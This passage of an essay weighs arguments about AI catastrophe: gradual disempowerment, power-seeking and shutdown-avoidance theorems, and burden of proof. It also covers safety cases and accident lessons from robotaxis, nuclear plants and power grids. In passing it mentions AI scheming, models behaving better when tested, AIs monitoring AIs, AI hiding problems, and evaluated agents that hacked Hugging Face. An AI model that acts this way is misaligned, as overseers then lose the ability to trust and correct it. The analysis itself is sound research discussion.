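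*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control without a hostile AI or a single breakthrough. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people. An employer has to offer wages that people will accept, and a government needs its citizens' taxes and their willingness to serve. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, those institutions have less reason to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think that preventing this would take great effort, including international coordination, comprehensive regulation and new fundamental research.

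In this scenario, every AI could do exactly what its developers and users intended, including the AI agents that replace staff at firms and ministries. Solving alignment would therefore not be enough to prevent the problem. The paper gives good reason to start work early on the economic and political effects of AI, but it is weaker support for the claim that alignment itself is urgent.

It also shows why a slow failure can be hard to correct. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, except that nobody could say when the failure began, and people might never agree that anything had gone wrong.

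*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues together with Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who argued in 2025 that AI could gradually wear down economic and political systems until they were at risk of collapse. According to the paper, such accounts assume that AI will advance without interruption while people lose power.

That assumption needs a defence. Advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations, huge investments and fairly stable governments. If AI damaged the institutions that provide these, AI progress might slow or stop, and people might get another chance to respond. This is a stronger objection to Kasirzadeh's scenario than to Kulveit's, because an economy could remain very productive after most people had lost their influence over it.

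### When the response makes things worse

Barak objected to the one-attempt argument because he expects many generations of AI, but he still takes several gradual disasters seriously. He described them in July 2026 in a Windows on Theory post, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, though he says not to take the year literally. People might use AI for a catastrophic cyberattack or a biological weapon. AI might escape human control. A small group might use it to seize power, or authoritarian countries might gain an advantage over democracies. But if AGI does turn out badly, he thinks the most likely cause is a "hot mess" in which many lesser problems combine.

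Barak is fairly optimistic about alignment. He thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning their failures relate to the task they were given. A model might exploit a loophole in its instructions or break an obvious rule to finish the task, but it generally doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing a long-term plan. If that remains true, developers can use AIs to monitor other AIs, because the monitors won't conspire with the systems they watch. He can't rule out that more capable models will start to scheme, and he wants developers to look for it throughout training.

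Barak is less sure what will happen when AI does much of the work of building its successors. He expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink over time, since staying the same would be a remarkable coincidence. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times in a million tasks. If that number falls by 10% with each generation, it will be about 12 after 20 generations, but if it rises by 10%, it will be about 670. After one generation the figures would be 90 and 110, and an ordinary test might not distinguish them. Barak thinks developers can make misalignment shrink if they invest enough, but he says this remains to be seen.

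Barak also gives a reason to doubt that people would quietly lose their influence. If AI caused widespread economic pain in a democracy, he argues, voters would force the government to act. People don't have to be useful to the economy to vote, so this is a reasonable reply to Kulveit and colleagues, at least where elections still work. But he worries that AI could weaken democracy too. Human officials sometimes leak information or resign when a government orders them to persecute its opponents, and AI systems might obey. Legislatures and courts may also be unable to restrain the executive, because they have been slower to adapt to AI.

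His example of a hot mess begins with job losses that people blame on AI. The public turns against the industry, construction of data centres slows, and companies reserve scarce computing power for their richest customers. Then terrorists use AI in a serious but limited attack. The American government panics and bans the general release of new models, so only the laboratories and the security services can use the best AI. China stops publishing its models and starts its own secret programme. Eventually one country believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to attack first.

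The terrorist attack in this story is a warning shot, and the government quickly responds with a ban. But the ban doesn't make AI any safer, because it moves the most powerful systems out of public view and helps start an arms race. Even if society acts on AI's failures, as critics expect, its response may not help.

Gradual progress does not guarantee a quick response either. Barak notes that society reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and he fears that AI may be more like climate change, with harm that is widely spread, politically disputed and slow to build up. He therefore doubts that a pause in AI development would automatically give society time to adapt, although he thinks governments should consider a pause they could verify.

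Barak would rather keep releasing advanced models to the public, with strong safeguards and close monitoring. Ordinary use by millions of people has helped researchers understand the risks so far, and he thinks a failure is more likely to go unnoticed inside a laboratory or a security agency. He still believes AI is more likely than not to turn out well.

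## Who bears the burden of proof

Barak thinks AI will probably turn out well, while Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Neither can prove his view, so people on both sides often argue about which side should have to prove its case.

Who bears the burden of proof depends on what the proof is for. Police can open an investigation on reasonable suspicion, but a jury needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict, and a drug company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it. With AI, people need different amounts of evidence to believe in an intelligence explosion, to spend money on alignment research, to restrict AI development, and to deploy a particular system. Someone who can't prove that an explosion is coming may still have a strong case for funding alignment research.

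### Believing in an intelligence explosion

David Thorstad, the philosopher who gave Carlsmith's fifth premise a probability of 0.5%, puts the burden of proof on people who predict an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) examines the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He finds this implausible from the start, so he wants strong evidence that it will happen, not just an argument that it could.

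One of Thorstad's reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling took eighteen times as much research as it had at the start. Thorstad expects AI researchers to have the same trouble, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

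A single slow step can also hold up everything else. If AI made nine tenths of the work instantaneous but couldn't speed up the last tenth, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Chip factories and power stations take time to build, and the transistors on the best chips are already only about ten atoms wide.

Thorstad also doubts that more computing power brings proportionally more intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear improvement. He invited his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete is an obvious candidate, though completing longer tasks is not quite the same as being more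 intelligent.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a simple model of an explosion:

rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty of improving further

If AI does the design work, the effort put into improving it grows in proportion to its intelligence, I. If the difficulty of improving it stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. Bostrom gets an explosion by supposing that the difficulty falls as 1/I. The rate of improvement is then proportional to I², and intelligence approaches infinity within a finite time, 18 months in his example. He inferred the falling difficulty from the steady progress of computers, assuming that the effort behind it had stayed roughly constant. Thorstad points out that the effort grew enormously, so the same history suggests that the difficulty was rising. He also mentions a 1960 model in which the world's population grew in the same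 accelerating way and became infinite by 2026.

The philosopher David Chalmers wants the sceptics to do more of the work. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out the argument in steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong:

1. Within centuries, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
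3. Within decades of that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each step of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that stops people or AIs from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers kept the term narrow because the conclusion would be true by definition if anything that prevents superintelligence counted as a defeater. A critic therefore can't just say that something will probably prevent superintelligence.

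Few critics did what Chalmers asked. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he counted about seven thorough sceptics among the 26 responses to his paper, and only three of them dealt with the argument in detail.

Thorstad does meet the demand by rejecting the third step. Chalmers supports that step by assuming that more intelligent designers build proportionally more intelligent systems. His example is Alan Turing, who helped design the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad seems right to reply that one example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence about what happens after many rounds of improvement.

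However, Thorstad and Chalmers are partly discussing different claims. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in 20 years. Thorstad notes that most accounts of an intelligence explosion involve faster growth, but Chalmers allows decades, so his argument could succeed even if the takeoff were that slow.

Thorstad also says that people who stop believing in an intelligence explosion will find it harder to show that anyone should act today, because later generations, richer and better informed, could deal with a more distant threat. But doubting an explosion gives little reason to think human-level AI is far away.

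### Believing that AI would seek power

In a June 2026 paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad asks for equally strong evidence that AIs with many different goals would try to take power from people. He accepts that power helps with most goals. But money would help him with many of his own goals, and he still wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that AIs would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

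Some researchers have tried to support this with mathematics. Thorstad concentrates on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which works by counting possible goals. In a simplified version, an AI can let people switch it off, which leaves it in one state forever, or it can stay on and choose among three other states. If we assign four different rewards to the four states in every possible order, the best reward is in one of the three "on" states three quarters of the time, so in that sense most goals favour staying on.

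Thorstad has three objections. First, the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, and an AI might avoid shutdown without disempowering anybody. Second, he imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the AI can never leave. By the same counting, most goals would favour Dreamland, so either engineers have an easy fix or counting states is a poor guide to how an intelligent system behaves. Third, training doesn't pick goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but it isn't just luck that most people don't become muggers.

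These are good objections to the theorem, but Thorstad is less convincing about the ordinary worry that training might go wrong. He argues that language models understand morality well, and reports that GPT-4o said no when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A chatbot's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what an agent will do when it has a task to finish. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could probably have explained why hacking is wrong, but they still did it. But the break-in doesn't show that AIs would disempower humanity. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments fail to establish that they would, which doesn't show that they won't.

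He ends the paper by saying that the current level of international concern about AI needs a correspondingly strong argument. But he has moved from what people should believe to what governments should do, and the two don't need the same evidence.

### Spending on research

Huw Price, a philosopher who used to direct a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, writes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms treat many patients for heart attacks they turn out not to have, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts set a high bar for conviction because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one.

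Price was answering a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. He objected that the editors couldn't have had enough evidence to dismiss doomsday, though he didn't try to show that it was likely.

How low the bar should be depends on the cost of acting and on how much good it would do. A simple rule is to act when

p × H × r > C

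where p is the probability of the catastrophe, H is the harm, r is the share of the risk that the action removes, and C is its cost. Suppose that a research programme costs 1, the catastrophe would do 10,000 of harm in the same units, and the research would remove a tenth of the risk. The programme is then worth its cost if p is above 1 / (10,000 × 0.1), or 0.1%. Someone who is 99.8% sure that there will be no catastrophe should still pay for it.

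The hardest number to estimate is r. If the research removed only a thousandth of the risk, the threshold would rise to 10%. We also have to compare doing the research now with doing it later. Suppose the same research done in ten years would still remove 9% of the risk. At 5% interest, setting aside 0.61 today would pay for it. Acting now therefore costs an extra 0.39 and removes an extra 1% of the risk, so p has to be above about 0.39% to justify acting now. If AGI might arrive within those ten years, the later work would remove less of the risk and the threshold would fall.

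A common objection is that this kind of reasoning could justify anything. If we count everyone who might ever live, we could put the harm at a quadrillion instead of 10,000, and the threshold falls to one in 100 trillion. Anyone with a frightening enough story could then demand money. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes belief rational because the stakes are infinite.

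The case for alignment research doesn't depend on probabilities that small or harms that large. In the Forecasting Research Institute's late-2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Even the superforecasters' figure is almost four times the first threshold above, though it is just below the threshold for acting now rather than in ten years.

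When a probability is very small, people also can't tell whether an action would help. A programme to guard against hostile aliens might attract their attention, so r could just as easily be negative. Alignment research could also backfire, for example by making dangerous systems easier to sell, but researchers can at least study whether it does.

The rule shows only that something is worth more than it costs, and a donor may have better uses for the money. Chalmers thinks that if there is even a 1% chance of an intelligence explosion within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which leaves plenty of others to work on problems like the environment. Hanson, who doubts that foom will happen, would also keep perhaps a hundred people on AI risk. They nearly agree on a low minimum, but that doesn't show how much larger the field should be.

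### Restricting development

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using guesses about the probability of existential risk to justify restricting AI, because a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can reasonably be expected to accept. They don't object to studying the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have to rely on intuition to estimate the risk of extinction from AI, because there is no comparable record or good theory to draw on. By contrast, insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of thousands of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with the record of small impacts. In the 2022 tournament, even after months of trying to persuade each other, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

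We can't decide whom to believe from forecasters' records on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that she never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another. Someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore have an excellent reputation.

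This matters more for restrictions than for research because restrictions cost more. Suppose a restriction costs 100 instead of 1, with the harm still at 10,000. If it removes a tenth of the risk, it is worth the cost only if the probability of catastrophe is above 10%, which is higher than either group's median. If it removes half, the threshold is 2%, so the median AI expert would support the restriction and the median superforecaster would oppose it. Both medians were high enough to justify the research programme, so the groups' disagreement mattered much less there.

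One reader replied under the essay that uncertainty counts against both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase it. They promised to defend that claim separately. They also list reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as worried people being more likely to join the field. They leave out reasons for underestimating it, such as many AI researchers and executives having careers and shares that depend on AI development continuing (Yampolskiy, 2021, *AI Risk Skepticism*). They justify the omission by saying that the burden is on those who want to limit freedom. That may be a good rule for a legislature, but it gives a lopsided picture of the risk.

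Other people's freedom is at stake as well as developers'. If a company stores explosives beside a school, the government can step in without requiring parents to calculate the chance of an accident. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that policymakers supplement experts' guesses at probabilities with other tools when planning for uncertain dangers.

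All this weakens the argument against restrictions, but it doesn't justify any particular one. Supporters of a restriction still have to show that it would reduce the danger. The ban in Barak's scenario increased the danger by moving the most powerful systems out of sight. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worth having even if the risk proved negligible. Compulsory incident reporting, which they also support, is probably one of them.

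### Deploying a system

When a company wants to release a dangerous product, it usually has to show that the product is safe. It can do this with a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator identifies what could go wrong and explains why its precautions are good enough, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument.

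An AI developer could argue that its system can't do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it wouldn't try. For a bookkeeping agent, showing that it can't move money may be enough. More capable systems with wider access can do more damage, so the developer has to rely on safeguards or alignment. To show that a very capable system wouldn't try to do harm, the developer would have to solve the problem Yudkowsky and Soares describe, that tests on weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones.

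Testing alone can't prove very much. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the whole species. A system would have to pass about 30 million tests without a failure to show a rate that low. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the result would be nearly worthless if the model behaved better when it recognised a test. A convincing safety case would therefore need secure containment or a much better understanding of how the model works.

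Companies under pressure can also quietly reverse the burden of proof. Price describes the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that the seals might fail in the cold, and the company recommended a delay. NASA officials objected angrily, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven astronauts died. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the official inquiry that they had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show it was safe. A safety case would have helped little that night unless someone with the power to stop the launch was willing to reject it.

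If no developer could write an acceptable safety case, requiring one would amount to a ban, and supporters of the requirement would have to justify it as a ban. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence as the possible harm grows, so a coding assistant without internet access would need only a short argument. The requirement should apply before risky tests as well as before public release, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still under evaluation.

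### Burdens met and burdens assigned

Some writing on AI risk puts the burden of proof on sceptics through the way it defines and classifies their views. Yampolskiy defines "AI risk denial" as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, but the consensus he describes is mainly among AI safety researchers and people who signed open letters. He is more careful about superintelligence, accepting that the evidence is weaker and calling doubters sceptics rather than deniers. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) sorts the sceptics' objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes the objections are wrong before examining them. It also compares waiting to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire. An extinguisher is cheap, so the comparison supports inexpensive precautions, but it doesn't justify banning the activity that creates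 the risk.

People who want more alignment research have justified at least a modest programme, as long as the research removes a reasonable share of the risk. They haven't shown that an intelligence explosion is likely, and meeting the low standard of proof for research isn't enough to justify burdensome restrictions. Thorstad has given good reasons to doubt an explosion, but no one has shown that the danger from AI is small enough to ignore. Those who expect society to correct AI's failures often expect their opponents to prove that it can't. That is fair when a failure would be small, as with Hanson's taxi scheduler. If a system could do irreversible harm, its developer should have to show that people could stop it in time, and nobody yet knows how to show that for AI much more capable than people.

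## How self-driving cars and power plants learned from accidents

People who expect society to correct AI's failures often point to cars and power plants. Both became much safer as engineers studied accidents, but their record also includes ignored warnings, failed repairs, and a company that failed to tell its regulator the worst part of a crash. Self-driving cars are the closest comparison because they already run on AI and investigators have documented their failures in detail.

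### A death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't order changes, spent 20 months on the case.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It determined that a crash was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and to leave such emergencies to the human operator.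 The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

Uber had also removed two safeguards. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. In the year before the crash, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, so it knew they got distracted.

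Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor ordered a suspension a week later. When Uber resumed that December, it drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two operators in the car and the Volvo's built-in braking system switched on. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, its revised software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber found several causes and changed both its software and the way it ran its tests, which is the kind of course correction the critics describe.

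The lesson spread less well beyond Uber. Uber had a strong reason to change after one of its cars killed someone, while its competitors could ignore the findings. When NTSB finished its report in November 2019, Arizona still had no process for reviewing developers' safety plans before they tested on its roads, so NTSB recommended one. It also wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to make developers' voluntary safety assessments mandatory.

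### What Cruise didn't mention

Five years later, on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over to get out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

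Cruise's managers knew about the dragging when they met officials of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the following day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the managers had tried to show the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full footage ten days after the meeting. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after finding that the vehicles were "not safe for public operation", as Hawkins reported in *California DMV suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit ‘effective immediately’* (2023).

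In November Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed how the software responded to a collision. Cruise estimated that the old software could have caused a similar accident once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it.

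Cruise changed the software within weeks but never recovered from leaving facts out of its account of the crash. That should encourage other companies to be honest, and it supports Hanson's view that outsiders can discipline a powerful organisation without understanding how it works. But the DMV could act only because the footage existed and another agency knew what it showed. If Cruise had held the only evidence and destroyed it, officials might have thought the car had simply stopped after an unavoidable collision.

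### One fault in three thousand cars

The safety record of Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, is the best evidence that AI can become safe through use. In a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had in the same areas. More recent company figures, repeated in BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, are similar.

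These are large differences, though the researchers worked for the company and the cars had driven too few miles to show how often they kill people. The US has roughly 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule from the discussion of safety cases, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars' death rate was lower.

A falling crash rate also doesn't guarantee fewer crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo has fewer crashes per million miles than before, but accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year because more of the cars were on the road. This is acceptable if the cars replace more dangerous drivers and every crash is small. If even one crash were intolerable, the total number of crashes would matter, and it would rise whenever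 the fleet grew faster than the crash rate fell.

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that a company can quickly repair a whole fleet of cars but can also easily introduce a fault into all of them. American drivers have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends a stop arm. Waymo had long programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. According to its filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault began with a release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on past the stop arm.

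All 3,067 cars ran the same software, so they all had the fault. Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, found the cause in October and repaired the software on every car between 5 and 17 November. Eight weeks passed between the first known failure and the last repair, and nobody was hurt. An ordinary carmaker would have had to write to thousands of owners and rely on them to visit a garage. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, so they covered roughly 16 million miles in those eight weeks, mostly while they still had the fault.

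People outside Waymo noticed many of its cars' failures. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* says that NHTSA began investigating after an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of one incident. In Austin, Texas, the school district documented 19 such incidents. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, asked whether the company had stopped driving while children were getting on and off buses, as the district had requested.

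Waymo had repaired one cause, but the same failure could still happen in other ways. The district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 12 January 2026, another Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus's signals were active. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the worker answered "No" and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

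In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the repair. More driving or closer attention from schools could explain some of this. But more than a year after the first known case, regulators still didn't know whether Waymo had solved a problem that is easy to see and that the company has strong reasons to fix.

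Waymo's experience on freeways was similar. It stopped using them in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, and returned in July, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* describes. On 5 November three of its cars entered the same closed construction zone near San Francisco. Six days later the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department's finding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways in other states too, and on 19 November it filed another recall, though it didn't yet have a remedy.

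The DMV treated an incident with no collision or injury as a warning and acted on it. It could act before Waymo understood the fault because the cars needed its permission to operate. California had already given officials another way to stop driverless cars, by ordering all of them out of an emergency area under rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies have two minutes to comply, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

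Shared software also changes the pattern of accidents. Suppose 3,000 human drivers each have a 1% chance of misreading a road closure each day. About 30 will do so on a typical day, and hardly ever more than 50. Now suppose that 3,000 identical cars have a 1% chance each day of a shared fault that makes all of them misread closures. The average is still 30 a day, but on 99 days out of 100 no car misreads a closure, and on the other day all 3,000 do. There might be no warning before that day, because the identical cars don't produce the steady supply of small accidents to study that human drivers do.

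In the policy brief *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) imagine a case of this kind. A company teaches its driverless taxis to brake when they detect a face near the windscreen, tests this successfully and sends the update to every taxi. City buses then start carrying advertisements with a singer's face, and the taxis brake suddenly whenever they come near these buses, causing thousands of collisions. Companies can reduce this danger by updating a few cars first, as Waymo did with its school-bus repair. But that helps only if the fault appears while few cars have the update, and in the taxi example it would not appear until the advertisements did.

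### Three Mile Island and the warning from Ohio

Nuclear power has a longer record. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed, though it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Other instruments made them think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. They didn't stop the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The containment building kept most of the radioactive material inside, and studies have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby.

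The industry had a warning 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at only 9% power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer saw what could have happened at full power and wrote memos urging the company to send plants clearer instructions. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate Three Mile Island, found that the company had not sent them before the accident.

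Davis-Besse therefore met Hanson's requirement of a concrete failure in a concrete design. Someone even understood the failure correctly, but the information didn't reach the operators who needed it.

The industry changed that after Three Mile Island. In December 1979 the companies that ran American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to collect reports of faults, circulate the lessons and inspect every plant. Inspectors grade the plants, and chief executives hear the results in front of their peers. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because another serious accident anywhere could have ended public support for all of them. In 2010 INPO's chief executive told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had gone from seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none.

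Automatic shutdowns are a useful measure because they were frequent and almost always harmless. A plant manager could investigate seven in a year, and other plants could learn from each one. INPO wasn't responsible for all of the improvement, since regulators also tightened the rules, owners had a financial incentive to reduce interruptions, and equipment got better. The number of shutdowns is also a poor measure of rare dangers. In 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant had belonged to INPO for more than 20 years, workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

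INPO also needed the backing of a regulator that could close plants, which made its peer pressure much more effective. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant hadn't changed enough. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's criticism helped force out the company's leaders only after the shutdown.

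### The alarm that failed silently

On 14 August 2003, a blackout left about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario without power. A joint American and Canadian task force found that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, had stopped working at 2:14 that afternoon. The software gave no sign that it had failed, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean the lines were fine.

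Over the next two hours, several high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut off. Another company phoned FirstEnergy to ask about a fault on a line they shared, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm and discounted the call. According to the task force, the operators could probably have prevented the wider blackout if they had cut off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time. But just before 4:06 another important line failed, and within about seven minutes the blackout had spread across eight states and Ontario.

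The failure developed gradually for almost two hours and then very fast. People had plenty of time to act while they didn't know about the problem, but almost none once it was obvious, so they responded too late. Unlike an overloaded grid, a misaligned AI might intentionally hide a problem, which could delay its discovery even longer.

The fault took weeks to find. Two parts of the alarm program had tried to change the same data at almost the same moment, which left the program stuck in an endless loop. The manufacturer, General Electric, said the software had run for more than three million hours in total without this happening. Long use had shown that the fault was rare, but people still lost power when it occurred.

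The response was slow but thorough. American power companies had founded a voluntary reliability council in 1968, after a large blackout in 1965 first showed the need for common rules. The task force found that the 2003 blackout shared several causes with earlier ones, including contact with trees and poorly trained operators. Congress authorised compulsory standards in 2005. The first, backed by fines of up to $1 million a day, took effect in June 2007, 42 years after the 1965 blackout.

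### Texas freezes three times

Accidents can recur even when people know the cause and the remedy, if nobody has to act. Cold weather disabled power stations in Texas in December 1989, and the state's utility commission recommended better protection against frost. In February 2011, cold weather disabled power stations there again, including many of the generators that had failed in 1989, and companies had to impose rolling blackouts that affected about 3.2 million customers. The federal energy regulator and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation found that companies had let the recommended measures lapse because they weren't compulsory.

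Their 2011 report again advised companies to insulate pipes, heat exposed instruments and prepare for winter, all of which power stations in colder states already did. But most of the advice remained voluntary, and a company that followed it would be paying to prevent a problem that might not recur for ten years.

In February 2021 a longer and colder storm hit Texas. At one point the grid operator had to cut off 20,000 megawatts of demand, and more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Early on 15 February, so many generators had failed that the grid's frequency fell so low that more would have disconnected automatically after nine minutes. Operators restored the frequency with about four and a half minutes left. Otherwise the whole grid might have gone down, and restarting it could have taken weeks.

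The legislature made winter preparation compulsory that June. During a cold spell in December 2022, the Texas grid operator didn't have to cut off anyone's power, though utilities in Tennessee and the Carolinas did. The cold spell was a milder test than 2021, so it is only modest evidence that the law worked.

Critics could find this somewhat encouraging, since even Texas acted eventually. But it acted only after three failures, the third much worse than the first two. The earlier failures were good warnings that showed the cause, the remedy and the likelihood of a repeat, yet they changed little because no one made the companies act on them. If the grid had been down for weeks in 2021, Texans would have learned the same lesson after far greater harm.

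### How much organisations learn from failure

Individual accidents can support almost any conclusion, so researchers have also compared many organisations over time. *Failing to Learn?* (Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, 2010) studied companies and government agencies that launch rockets into orbit. It found that experience of failure reduced an organisation's chance of another failed launch more than experience of success did, and that organisations forgot what they had learned from failure more slowly than what they had learned from success.

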